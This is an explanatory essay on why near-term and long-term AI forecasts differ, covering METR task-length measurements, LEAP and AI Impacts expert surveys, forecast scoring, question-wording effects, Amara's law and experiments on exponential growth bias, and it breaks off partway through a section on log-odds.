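# Why expectations about AI differ between near and distant time horizons

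## What near and distant forecasts are, and how they can be compared

Some forecasting questions about artificial intelligence concern the next few months, such as how long a programming task the best system will be able to complete by December. Others concern 2050 or 2100, such as whether machines will by then do most of the work that people do now. The same forecasters often answer both kinds of question, and their answers can be hard to reconcile.

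Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and industry leaders. The panel forecast a measure of AI's software skill from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve to find the task length at which the system succeeds at a given rate, here 80%. The best system stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Most of the progress the experts expected over eight months had appeared in under three weeks. Yet according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their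 AI Timelines*, the same survey produced a median date of 2050 for AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Part of this gap comes from what is being forecast rather than how far away it is. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can check the result. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that even an eight-hour time horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and lack such a clear test of success. Since then METR has added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities still rise exponentially on the new plot, though models remain weaker where the work calls for judgment.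 So the experts could be badly wrong about December and still right about 2050. Testing whether distance itself changes people's judgment requires comparing forecasts of the same thing in the same units.

### Probabilities by date and chances per year

A forecast horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it concerns. A forecast made in May 2026 about the end of that year has a horizon of about eight months, and one about 2050 has a horizon of 24 years. Short-range here means up to about three years ahead and long-range means ten years or more. (METR calls its own measure a "time horizon", which is a different thing: it is the length of a task.)

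Most forecasts of a single event take the form of a cumulative probability, the chance that the event will have happened by a given date. This number can only stay level or rise as the date moves out, since everything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050. To compare two dates fairly, it helps to convert to the annual hazard: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is the same every year, the conversion is short. With a hazard *h*, the chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *n* years is that number multiplied by itself *n* times. The cumulative probability *P* is whatever remains:

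P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

A hazard of 2% a year gives a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, that the event happens within ten years. Adding up ten years at 2% gives 20%, which is slightly too high because the event can happen for the first time only once. A probability P over n years converts back to a constant yearly hazard h by the formula h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

The median date is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. If the event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, given that it hasn't happened already, reaching 50% takes about 35 years, so a forecaster who held this view at the end of 2026 would give a median date of 2061. The most likely single year would be 2027, at 2%. The chance that the event happens in 2061 itself is only about 1%, because it may well have happened already. A late median date is therefore compatible with a real chance of an early arrival,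 and does not mean that the forecaster expects the event around that date.

The panel's 2050 is a conditional median. The median expert gave an 80% chance that such AI would arrive before 2100 and, assuming it does, a 50% chance that it would arrive by 2050. Half of 80% is 40%, so these answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and the overall chance must reach 50% some years later. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers, and perhaps no single panellist holds exactly this pair of views, but it is good enough for a comparison. A 40% chance over 24 years and an 80% chance over 74 years both work out at a little over 2% a year.

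### Four meanings of "differ"

That last result shows the simplest reason near and distant forecasts can differ, which is that a later date gives the event more time to happen. The experts' forecast rises from 40% to 80%, but the implied probability for any one year hardly changes, so the rise doesn't reflect a change of mind about AI and needs no psychological explanation. Comparisons that don't adjust for the extra time will show "disagreement" between horizons everywhere.

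Near and distant forecasts can also imply different rates of progress. The median expert expected an increase from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in a little over eight months of 2026, which means one doubling about every seven months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the rate from 2019 through 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, measured at a 50% success rate, so the experts were in effect extending the trend through December 2026. But their median date for reaching eight hours was 2030, which implies that each doubling after 2026 would take 29 to 39 months, depending on when in 2030 the threshold is reached. The panel's superforecasters, generalists with a strong record in earlier tournaments, expected eight hours in 2028, which implies 10 to 20 months per doubling. The sample of the general public expected it in 2037, which implies seven years or more per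 doubling.

The experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown from January 2027, or they may have answered the two questions separately and never checked one answer against the other. The medians alone can't settle which, but the mismatch between the answers needs some explanation other than the longer time horizon.

Near and distant forecasts can also err in opposite directions, with forecasts at one distance tending to be too high and forecasts at the other too low. The best-known claim of this kind is Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. A recent short-range AI forecast was too low instead. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the length of task that AI would be able to complete with a 50% success rate by the end of the year. The median forecast was 24 hours, with a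 one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time could manage about five hours. By early March Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12, and Cotra judged the software forecasts "much too conservative" with ten months of the year left. Measurements at that length are very uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours), so the size of the error is unclear.

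Errors identified early, like this one, also include a larger share of underestimates than a complete record would. A forecast of the level AI will reach by December can turn out too low in March, but nobody can show that it was too high until December. The same goes for "by 2050" questions, which can close early only if the event happens. Measuring the direction of error properly therefore requires waiting until the whole batch can be judged.

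The balance of hope and worry may also change with distance. In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of experts expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive, against 42.0% of the public. Within weeks, the panel also judged a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. These views are compatible, because a technology can do great good overall and still cause a disaster. But the harm forecast is a cumulative probability over a quarter of a century, and a steady risk of less than 3% a year would be enough to push it past 50%. A person who says "unlikely this year" and "likely by 2050" may be equally worried about every year in between. Only a change in the annual risk, or in how people weigh benefits against harms, would show that worry grows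 with distance.

### How forecasts are scored, and why distant ones rarely are

Once the outcome is known, the organisers resolve the question by the rules they stated in advance. They then usually score each forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For example, if a forecaster gives a 70% chance that some model will pass a given mark by December, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if one does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25.

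A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores on individual questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 on a leaderboard run by the Forecasting Research Institute. A forecaster would score 0.081 by giving a probability of about 72% to each of a series of events that all then happened. Scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some sets are much easier than others.

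A good Brier score requires two skills, both described in the instructions given to language models in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025). The first is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About one in five of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 20% likely should occur. The second is distinguishing events that will happen from those that won't. Statisticians call this "resolution", a word also used for determining the outcome of a forecast question. A forecaster in a town where it rains on 30% of days can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, but that forecast doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

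Calibration can only be judged over many forecasts, because a single outcome can't show whether 20% was the right probability. Very few distant AI forecasts have resolved so far. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count this lack of resolved forecasts among the main reasons to regard the field as immature.

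For rare or distant events, a decade of waiting provides only about as much information about forecasters' accuracy as a handful of ordinary short-range questions. Suppose one forecaster puts the hazard of an event at 2% a year and another puts it at 10%, a very large disagreement. After one year without the event, their Brier scores are 0.0004 and 0.01, which are nearly the same. After ten such years, the evidence is still modest. A decade without the event had an 82% chance of happening if the first forecaster was right and a 35% chance if the second was, so an observer who began with no preference between them should favour the first by a little over two to one.

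Organisers have tried to work around this. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), another project of the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 170 people to debate long-run dangers to humanity. It offered prizes for accuracy only on questions about 2024 and 2030 (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, 2023), since nobody could pay out on forecasts for 2100.

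It is hard to agree on whether something as vague as human-level AI has arrived, so LEAP lets its panel decide. Its question about AI that outperforms professionals asks whether more than half the panellists will agree that such AI exists. This gives the question a clear way to resolve, but it also means that people are forecasting their colleagues' future opinions along with the technology. The approach has already caused trouble. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* pointed out an error in how it had presented a question framed this way, and the institute revised both the post and the underlying report.

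Tournament questions must resolve cleanly, so forecasters practise only on ones that are specific, tied to a date and easy to verify. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) objects that real decisions seldom involve such questions. The objection is fair when a tournament record is used to judge forecasts of how AI will have changed society by 2050. It applies less to forecasts of benchmark scores a few months ahead, which resolve about as cleanly as any question can.

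### Who makes the forecasts

The name "superforecasters" comes from a four-year tournament on geopolitical and economic questions run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered it in 2011. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) recounts that they put the most accurate 2% of their volunteers in teams and won easily, even against intelligence analysts. Tetlock attributed this success more to habits of mind, above all a readiness to change an opinion when the facts changed, than to special knowledge.

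According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025), most of LEAP's superforecasters come from that original pool, and the rest earned their place through a public forecasting site. Later research found that their advantage lasted over several years of geopolitical forecasting. Being a superforecaster is therefore evidence of skill on questions that resolved fairly soon. Nobody has yet been able to test whether that skill carries over to forecasts for 2050.

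Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject. In the XPT they came mostly from universities, research labs and think tanks, and LEAP adds people from industry. They understand the technology better than most superforecasters do, but they were not selected for forecasting accuracy, and many have no scored record.

The leaders of AI companies overlap with this group, but their best-known forecasts come from interviews and announcements. Sarma and colleagues note that some of them place human-level AI one to four years away. Others expect AI to cure all diseases and greatly speed up economic growth by the 2030s, according to the LEAP report summary that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes. These leaders see unreleased systems before anyone else does, but they are also raising money based on what they predict. Many of their statements can't be scored. For example, Mark Zuckerberg of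 Meta says that superintelligence is "in sight", which gives no date or probability to check. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts his remark with the panel's later dates.

Members of the public have neither the superforecasters' record nor the experts' specialist knowledge, and surveys include them mainly for comparison. In the spring 2026 survey, their forecast for December was 3 hours, close to the experts' 3.4. But their forecast of when AI would reach the eight-hour mark differed from the experts' by seven years and from the superforecasters' by nine.

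## How the wording of a question changes the answer

The research project AI Impacts, led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will match people at everything. It words the question in several ways and randomly assigns the versions to respondents. The groups are otherwise alike, so when their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording caused the difference.

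### The AI Impacts surveys

In 2016 and 2022, AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and received 352 and 738 responses respectively. In 2023 it added four more publication venues and received 2,778 responses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) found that researchers from the new venues held much the same opinions as the rest. A fourth survey, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents. The full title of its report, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, ends "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved closer again. Most of what follows uses the 2023 data, which are public.

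About 15% of the people contacted in 2023 took part, compared with 4% in a similar survey of AI researchers, according to AI Impacts. AI Impacts kept the topic out of the invitation and paid participants to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views about AI's future. Some of that bias may remain, but it matters less for comparing two wordings, since it should affect the group that saw each wording about equally.

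Each respondent gave three probabilities for the event, each paired with a year, for example 10% within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. AI Impacts turned each respondent's answers into a full curve of cumulative probability by fitting a gamma distribution, whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each calendar year. The published "50% date" is the year in which this average crosses 50%.

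### Tasks and occupations

Some respondents gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave dates for full automation of labor, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both definitions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, or one very complicated task. Machines that can do every task can therefore do every occupation, and full automation should come no later than HLMI. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that the researchers' answers come out the other way round in every survey:

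| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI by | 50% chance of full automation by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether researchers expect AI to do everything better than people and then go mostly unused for several generations. Probably few do, since hardly anyone saw the questions about AI's abilities and its use side by side.

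The two curves look much closer at the early end. The 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years at the 50% mark. But counting from 2023, the wait for full automation is between three and four times as long at both marks. The wait for a 10% chance is four years for HLMI and 14 for full automation, and the wait for a 50% chance is 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. The smaller early gap therefore doesn't by itself show that researchers roughly agree about the near future but not the distant one.

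Annual hazards show the same thing. The HLMI curve implies a chance of a little under 3% a year, both before 2027 and from then until 2047. The full automation curve implies about 0.75% a year, also both early and late. With a constant hazard, reaching 50% takes about 6.6 times as long as reaching 10%, so a ten-year gap at the 10% mark grows to about 66 years at the 50% mark. Constant hazards therefore explain the wider gap at 50%, but not why the word "occupation" makes the event seem just over a quarter as likely in any given year.

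In an earlier version of the 2023 paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) said they did not know why the HLMI and full automation forecasts differed, and listed some possible reasons. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This can't explain the whole gap. The full automation curve reaches 20% in 2051, when the HLMI curve is already above 50%. For the assumption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to expect disruption to block or delay automation in at least three cases out of five.

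Another possibility is that "occupation" brings physical work to mind. Respondents to the automation question also named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and their answers don't fit this explanation well. The largest group, 91 answers, fell under computer and mathematical work, followed by science with 77 and healthcare practitioners, whose work is often physical, with 56.

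The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of the occupation they expected to be automated last. People who have just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs. Respondents may also have been thinking about when employers would actually replace people, despite the instruction not to. AI Impacts didn't vary these features one at a time, so its data can't separate their effects.

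Readers of the survey mostly see the earlier date, which is the one for HLMI. AI Impacts' announcement of the 2022 results, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), gave a headline figure of 37 years to HLMI and acknowledged that leaving out the automation answers biased this figure. Of seven later papers that cited a date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

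Comparing proportions also helps interpret the revisions between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24 and the wait for full automation from 142 to 93, both by a little over a third. The automation answers look far more volatile in calendar years, because the automation date moved 48 years earlier and the HLMI date 13. The revisions from 2016 to 2022 don't fit this pattern, since the HLMI date hardly changed while the automation date moved 28 years later.

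Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. AI Impacts asked about 32 such tasks in both 2022 and 2023, including folding laundry and writing a hit song. Researchers expected AI to be able to do most of them within about ten years, and their forecasts moved one year earlier on average between the two surveys.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

AI Impacts also varied the form of the answer. In the fixed-probabilities version, half the respondents received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and filled in the number of years until the event would be that likely. In the fixed-years version, the other half received three periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years, and filled in the probability that the event would happen within each. A person with a settled view would give answers on the same probability curve in either version.

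*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 survey, gives the raw answers. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median answers for HLMI were five years for a 10% chance and 20 years for a 50% chance. In the fixed-years version, the median researcher gave a 10% chance within ten years and a 50% chance within 40, so the wait was twice as long at both probabilities. Grace and colleagues found the same doubling in the averaged curves, which put the 50% date 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 in the fixed-years version. AI Impacts doesn't know which version is more accurate, so it gives them equal weight, and its published date of 2047 falls between their separate dates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

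The effect also appears for single occupations. In the fixed-years version, the median researcher gave a 90% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. In the fixed-probabilities version, more than 85% of researchers gave an earlier date for a 90% chance, most of them much earlier. For full automation, the effect is smaller at a 10% chance, with median answers of 40 and 50 years.

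The surveys don't show why the wording matters. One plausible reason is that respondents treat the numbers on the form as hints. When the form lists 40 years, they may infer that the event could well take that long. When they have to give a year for a 90% chance, they may infer that the event will happen sooner or later, and anyone who doubts it can only write a very large number. Some people did, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

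AI Impacts also estimated a date in a third way. It asked researchers how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they joined it, then extended that pace forward. The median projection was 19 years, which is fairly close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 for full automation, although each projection covers one area of AI rather than everything people do.

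### How averaging moves the ends of the curve

Adamczewski tested the two processing steps between the answers and the published dates. Curve fitting looked like the weaker step. A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve turned this into 99.98%. When Adamczewski used curves that pass through all three points instead, the combined result hardly changed.

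How the answers are averaged matters much more. For full automation, the median probability in the fixed-years version was 0% within ten years and 2% within 20. The means were 6% and 12%, because a minority gave high numbers. The published 10% chance by 2037 mostly reflects that minority. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median date for a 10% chance was 2063, 40 years after the survey.

At the far end, averaging has the opposite effect. Suppose a quarter of respondents think full automation will never happen, and the rest are certain it will happen by 2150. The average probability then stops at 75% and never reaches 80%, even though the median respondent is certain that full automation will happen by 2150. The real answers are less extreme but have a similar shape. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of researchers near 0% and another near 100%. The averaged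 curve for full automation doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

Adamczewski's own version uses the median probability for each year and pools the HLMI and automation answers with equal weight. It gives a 20% chance by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. Part of the drop from 2843 to 2103 comes from including the earlier HLMI dates, and the rest from the change to medians. Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is the better choice, and picked it largely for convenience. Pooling is also odd when the two questions drew such different answers and nobody gave a forecast for the mixture, though it discourages people from quoting whichever date suits them.

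The choice between mean and median may even change the direction of a revision. According to Grace and colleagues, the averaged 10% date for full automation moved later between 2016 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey, gives a median answer of 50 years for that mark, which points to 2066. The 2023 median of 40 years points to 2063, slightly earlier. (These medians come only from the fixed-probabilities version, so the other half of the sample could also account for the difference.)

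### The dispute over the 2030 scenarios

Wording can also cause problems in questions about much nearer dates. In 2025, the first LEAP survey described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant without transformative effects. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute then asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one.

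The institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, objected that the figure was a predicted share of votes, not a probability. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain the candidate will win.

titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows with worked examples that the difference can be large. An expert might give rapid progress a 23% chance, and think that 90% of the panel would recognise it if it came and 20% would claim to see it even if it hadn't. This expert should expect 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%, of the panel to vote that rapid progress happened. Since the institute scores these forecasts by squared error, 36% is also the best answer to give. Conversely, an expert with the same opinion of the panel who answered 23% would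 believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

Nobody knows how many panellists reasoned like this. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted to misreading it. Panellists who wrote down their own probability gave the number the institute first thought it had. The 23% therefore mixes answers to different questions, and correcting the report can't separate them.

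The institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will pick the rapid scenario. It defended the question because a vote can be scored, and argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings. That seems fair, as this was one question out of 18, although it was one of the few about AI progress as a whole. titotal suggested asking experts directly for their probability and adding a separate question about the vote, so that the first answer would show what they believe and the second could be scored.

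Bouchard also objected that even the slow scenario contained a lot of progress, including household robots that can load a dishwasher. A panellist who expected less still had to choose it as the closest match. Calling it "slow" may also have made that much progress look like the minimum, much as a list of years on a form can make some dates look normal.

### Could wording account for the late dates?

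The two versions of the HLMI question used the same definition and assumptions, and differed only in whether respondents gave a probability for a set year or a year for a set probability. Different ideas of what HLMI is therefore can't explain a factor of two between the answers. The gap suggests that many researchers don't already have a probability in mind for each future year, but work one out when they see the form. Adamczewski mentions that a purist might call expert opinion on the matter "undefined or unstable" rather than divided. The contrast between tasks and occupations is weaker evidence for this, because respondents may have been picturing different events.

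Weakly held views can still contain information. The wording barely changed from 2022 to 2023, yet both 50% dates came forward by a similar proportion, so the researchers were responding to something other than the wording. None of the wordings produced a typical date that was soon, either. The fixed-probabilities version of the HLMI question drew the earliest answers, and even there the typical respondent placed the 50% date about 17 to 20 years away. Around 15% of respondents to that version said seven years or less. Wording can move the typical date from about 2040 to well past 2100, but it doesn't explain why so few researchers in 2023 expected a 50% chance by 2030.

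Question wording may explain part of the slowdown after 2026 in LEAP's spring forecasts of how long a software task AI can complete. LEAP asked its panel what task length AI would reach in December 2026, but for eight-hour tasks it gave the length and asked for the date. This resembles the difference between fixed years and fixed probabilities in the AI Impacts surveys, although the later answers in those surveys came from people who were given a date, while in LEAP they came from people who had to name one. If the wording doubled the panel's wait for eight-hour tasks, as it doubled the wait for HLMI, removing that effect would reduce the time it takes task length to double from 29–39 months to 14–20 months. That is still at least twice the seven months implied by the panel's December 2026 forecast.

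## How the shape of a trend misleads forecasters

The LEAP experts expected the length of tasks AI can complete to double about every seven months through December 2026, and then to grow at a quarter of that pace or less. Question wording may explain some of this expected slowdown, and so may the way people extrapolate curves. If someone extends a rising curve in a straight line, their errors change with how far ahead they forecast, even if they feel no differently about the distant future. The size and direction of these errors depend on the shape of the curve.

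### Amara's law

Amara's law is that people tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. It is named after Roy Amara, president of the Institute for the Future, a think tank. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates this wording to 1978 and also quotes *Libraries of the Future* (1965), in which J.C.R. Licklider wrote that people overestimate what can be done in one year and underestimate what can be done in five or ten. Licklider already called this "a modern maxim", so Amara was probably restating a familiar idea. Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, adds that nobody is sure when or where Amara first said it, though colleagues think it was in the 1960s or 1970s. Bill Gates's 1996 version, which the quotation site WIST (2023) records, contrasts two years with ten.

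These versions differ in what they claim. Licklider and Gates gave numbers of years, so a record of dated forecasts could prove them wrong. Amara gave none, so a believer can assign any disappointment to the short run and any later success to the long run. Licklider also wrote about what can be done, while Amara wrote about a technology's effect, which may come years after the technology becomes possible.

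A proper test of Amara's law needs forecasts recorded at the time, for the same quantity at a near and a distant horizon. The law predicts that the near forecasts will be too high on average and the distant ones too low. If both are too low, that counts against the law, however large the errors are. The test must also use technologies chosen before anyone knew how they would turn out. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) illustrates the law with digital music and the commercial internet, which met obstacles early on and later changed whole industries. These cases show that the pattern can happen, but they are weak evidence of how common it is, because technologies that disappointed people early and kept disappointing them would not be chosen as examples.

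### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

Suppose a quantity doubles every six months and now stands at 1. A year ago it stood at 0.25, so it has gained 0.75. A forecaster who expects the same gain every year will predict 1.75 in one year and 4.75 in five. The true figures will be 4 and 1,024, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 2.3 after one year and more than 200 after five.

People who expect technology to grow in a straight line when it grows exponentially will underestimate its progress next year as well as in the distant future. An exponential curve keeps getting steeper, so a straight line through two past points runs below it from then on. Linear thinking can therefore explain why people underestimate the long run, as Amara's law says, but not why they overestimate the short run.

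To produce both errors, the expected path has to start above the real one and end below it. This can happen with adoption. Many technologies spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users, which traces an S-curve. Take this one, where *A* is the percentage of people using a technology *t* years after its launch:

A(t) = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.6(t − 10)))

Suppose the percentage of people using a technology t years after launch is 100 / (1 + e^(−0.6(t − 10))). The 10 is the year in which adoption reaches half the population, and the 0.6 sets how steep the curve is. A forecaster at launch expects everyone to be using the technology in 20 years and assumes steady growth of 5 percentage points a year. In year 5 the forecast is 25%, but actual adoption is 4.7%. In year 10 both are 50%. In year 15 the forecast is 75%, but actual adoption is 95%. The forecast is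 too high in the early years and too low later, which is the pattern known as Amara's law.

This forecaster was right about how far the technology would spread and roughly how long it would take, and wrong only about the path. Nothing in the early data suggests 5 points a year, since adoption rises by just 0.2 points in the first year. A forecaster who waits until year 5 and extends the growth of the past year makes quite different errors:

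| Year | Actual adoption | 5 points a year from launch | Same gain in points as from year 4 to 5 | Same percentage growth as from year 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.3% | 30% | 6.8% | 8.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 85% |
| 15 | 95% | 75% | 26% | over 100% |

Only the even spread from launch produces Amara's pattern. Adding the latest gain in points produces forecasts that stay too low for decades. Extending the latest percentage growth works very well for a year but gives an impossible answer by year 11. A forecaster with the data available in year 5 can hardly tell an exponential from an S-curve, because the two differ by less than a fifth of a point in year 6.

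So a curved trend alone doesn't explain Amara's law. The forecaster must also expect a lot from the start, out of enthusiasm or because of beliefs about the final outcome.

### Experiments on exponential growth

Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how people extend exponential trends. *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* (Teichman and Zamir, 2022) describes the classic experiment, published by William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria in 1975. Participants saw an index of air pollution for each year from 1970 to 1974, either as a graph or as the numbers 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some of them gave an intuitive prediction for 1979. The index grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, so the right answer is about 22,000. 90% of participants gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it. The tendency to underestimate exponential growth is now known as exponential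 growth bias.

In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar report that the 1975 answers fit well with a formula in which people multiply, but by far too little. Straight-line thinking therefore doesn't quite describe what the participants did. Most people used about 0.20 of the true exponent when they saw numbers and about 0.04 when they saw a graph. Leaving aside a second multiplier that raised some people's answers, these fractions reduce growth of 172% a year to 22% for numbers and 4% for graphs. At 22% a year, pollution in 1979 would be about 400, which is lower even than the 613 reached by repeating the last yearly gain of 93 points.

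Timmers and Wagenaar then tested falling series instead of rising ones. They gave 35 students at Utrecht 30 seconds for each series and asked some of them for the value five years on. For instance, a series that drops from 22,026 to 403 in four years should reach 3 in another five. The best quarter of these students answered correctly, and the median student's answers implied an exponent between 0.54 and 0.65 times the correct one. Falling series are probably easier because the numbers shown already include most of the drop, and the answer can't go below zero. A forecaster may therefore do better with the cost per computation than with the number of computations per dollar, although the two contain the same information.

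The falling series are also evidence against a pure straight-line theory. A straight line through a falling exponential soon drops below zero, so it exaggerates the decline, but most of the students understated it.

Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, repeated the test in March 2020, when the news was full of warnings about exponential growth. They asked 227 people, nearly all students at Swiss universities in fields outside science and mathematics, to imagine a country with 974 cases of a disease. One group read that cases grew by 26% a day, and the other read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer for the number of cases after 30 days was about a million. The median answer was 15,000 in the growth-rate group, where 90% answered too low, and 256,000 in the doubling-time group, where 67% did.

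The bias was much weaker for a slower outbreak, which would reach about 13,000 cases. The median answer was 5,000 among people told that cases grew 9% a day, and 15,000, slightly too high, among those told that cases doubled every eight days. The difference between the outbreaks is a problem for a popular model that treats people's beliefs as a fixed blend of straight-line and exponential growth, because the growth-rate group's median answers imply a blend that is about 15% exponential for the slow outbreak and less than 1% for the fast one.

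Knowing about the bias didn't protect the students from it. In the two groups, 83% and 91% thought that most other participants had answered the fast-growth question too low, but most had done so themselves. They had even more trouble with a change in the growth rate. The experiment also asked how many cases the country would avoid by slowing growth from the fast rate to the slow one. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that, among students who answered this question first, about 66% of the growth-rate group and 76% of the doubling-time group gave a number smaller than the difference between their own two forecasts. People who make this mistake would also underestimate how much a change in doubling time affects a technology.

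One experiment did find errors that look like Amara's law. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the total number of coronavirus cases on each of the past five days. The average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, which was above the actual curve for the first three days and below it for the last two, as in the adoption example. Because the guesses were about past days, they don't show what the same people would have forecast.

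Lammers and colleagues also found that breaking a forecast into steps helps. In another experiment, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then guessed the total 15 days ahead. Those who first wrote down a guess for each three-day step gave final answers 173% higher than those who guessed only the final total. Showing people a longer history doesn't seem to help, judging by the title of *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*.

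Logarithmic graphs, on which each doubling takes up the same height, have helped people judge growth in some experiments. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 participants badly underestimated growth on ordinary graphs but came close to the right values on logarithmic ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* found more mixed results. Logarithmic graphs also helped people compare future growth in that study, but people misread the small marks on the axis, and on one question they overestimated growth, while people using the ordinary graph underestimated it.

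It is unclear how much of this applies to AI forecasters. The participants were mostly students and members of the public giving quick, intuitive answers, while experts can calculate theirs. The LEAP experts' forecasts also don't fit the experimental results. People who use too small a growth factor should forecast too little growth from the first month, but the experts' forecasts slow down only after December 2026. Exponential growth bias could explain this if the experts calculated the December figure and guessed the one for the later date.

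### Extending benchmark scores in log-odds

A benchmark score can't go above 100%, so it can't grow exponentially for long. It tends to behave more like the adoption curve. When an AI system is weak, almost every problem is far beyond it, so an improvement lets it solve only a few more. In the middle of the range, many problems are just out of reach, and the same improvement lets it solve a lot of them. Near the top, only the hardest problems are left, so the score rises slowly again.

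Forecasters can allow for this by working with odds instead of percentages. The odds are the share of problems the system solves divided by the share it fails, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

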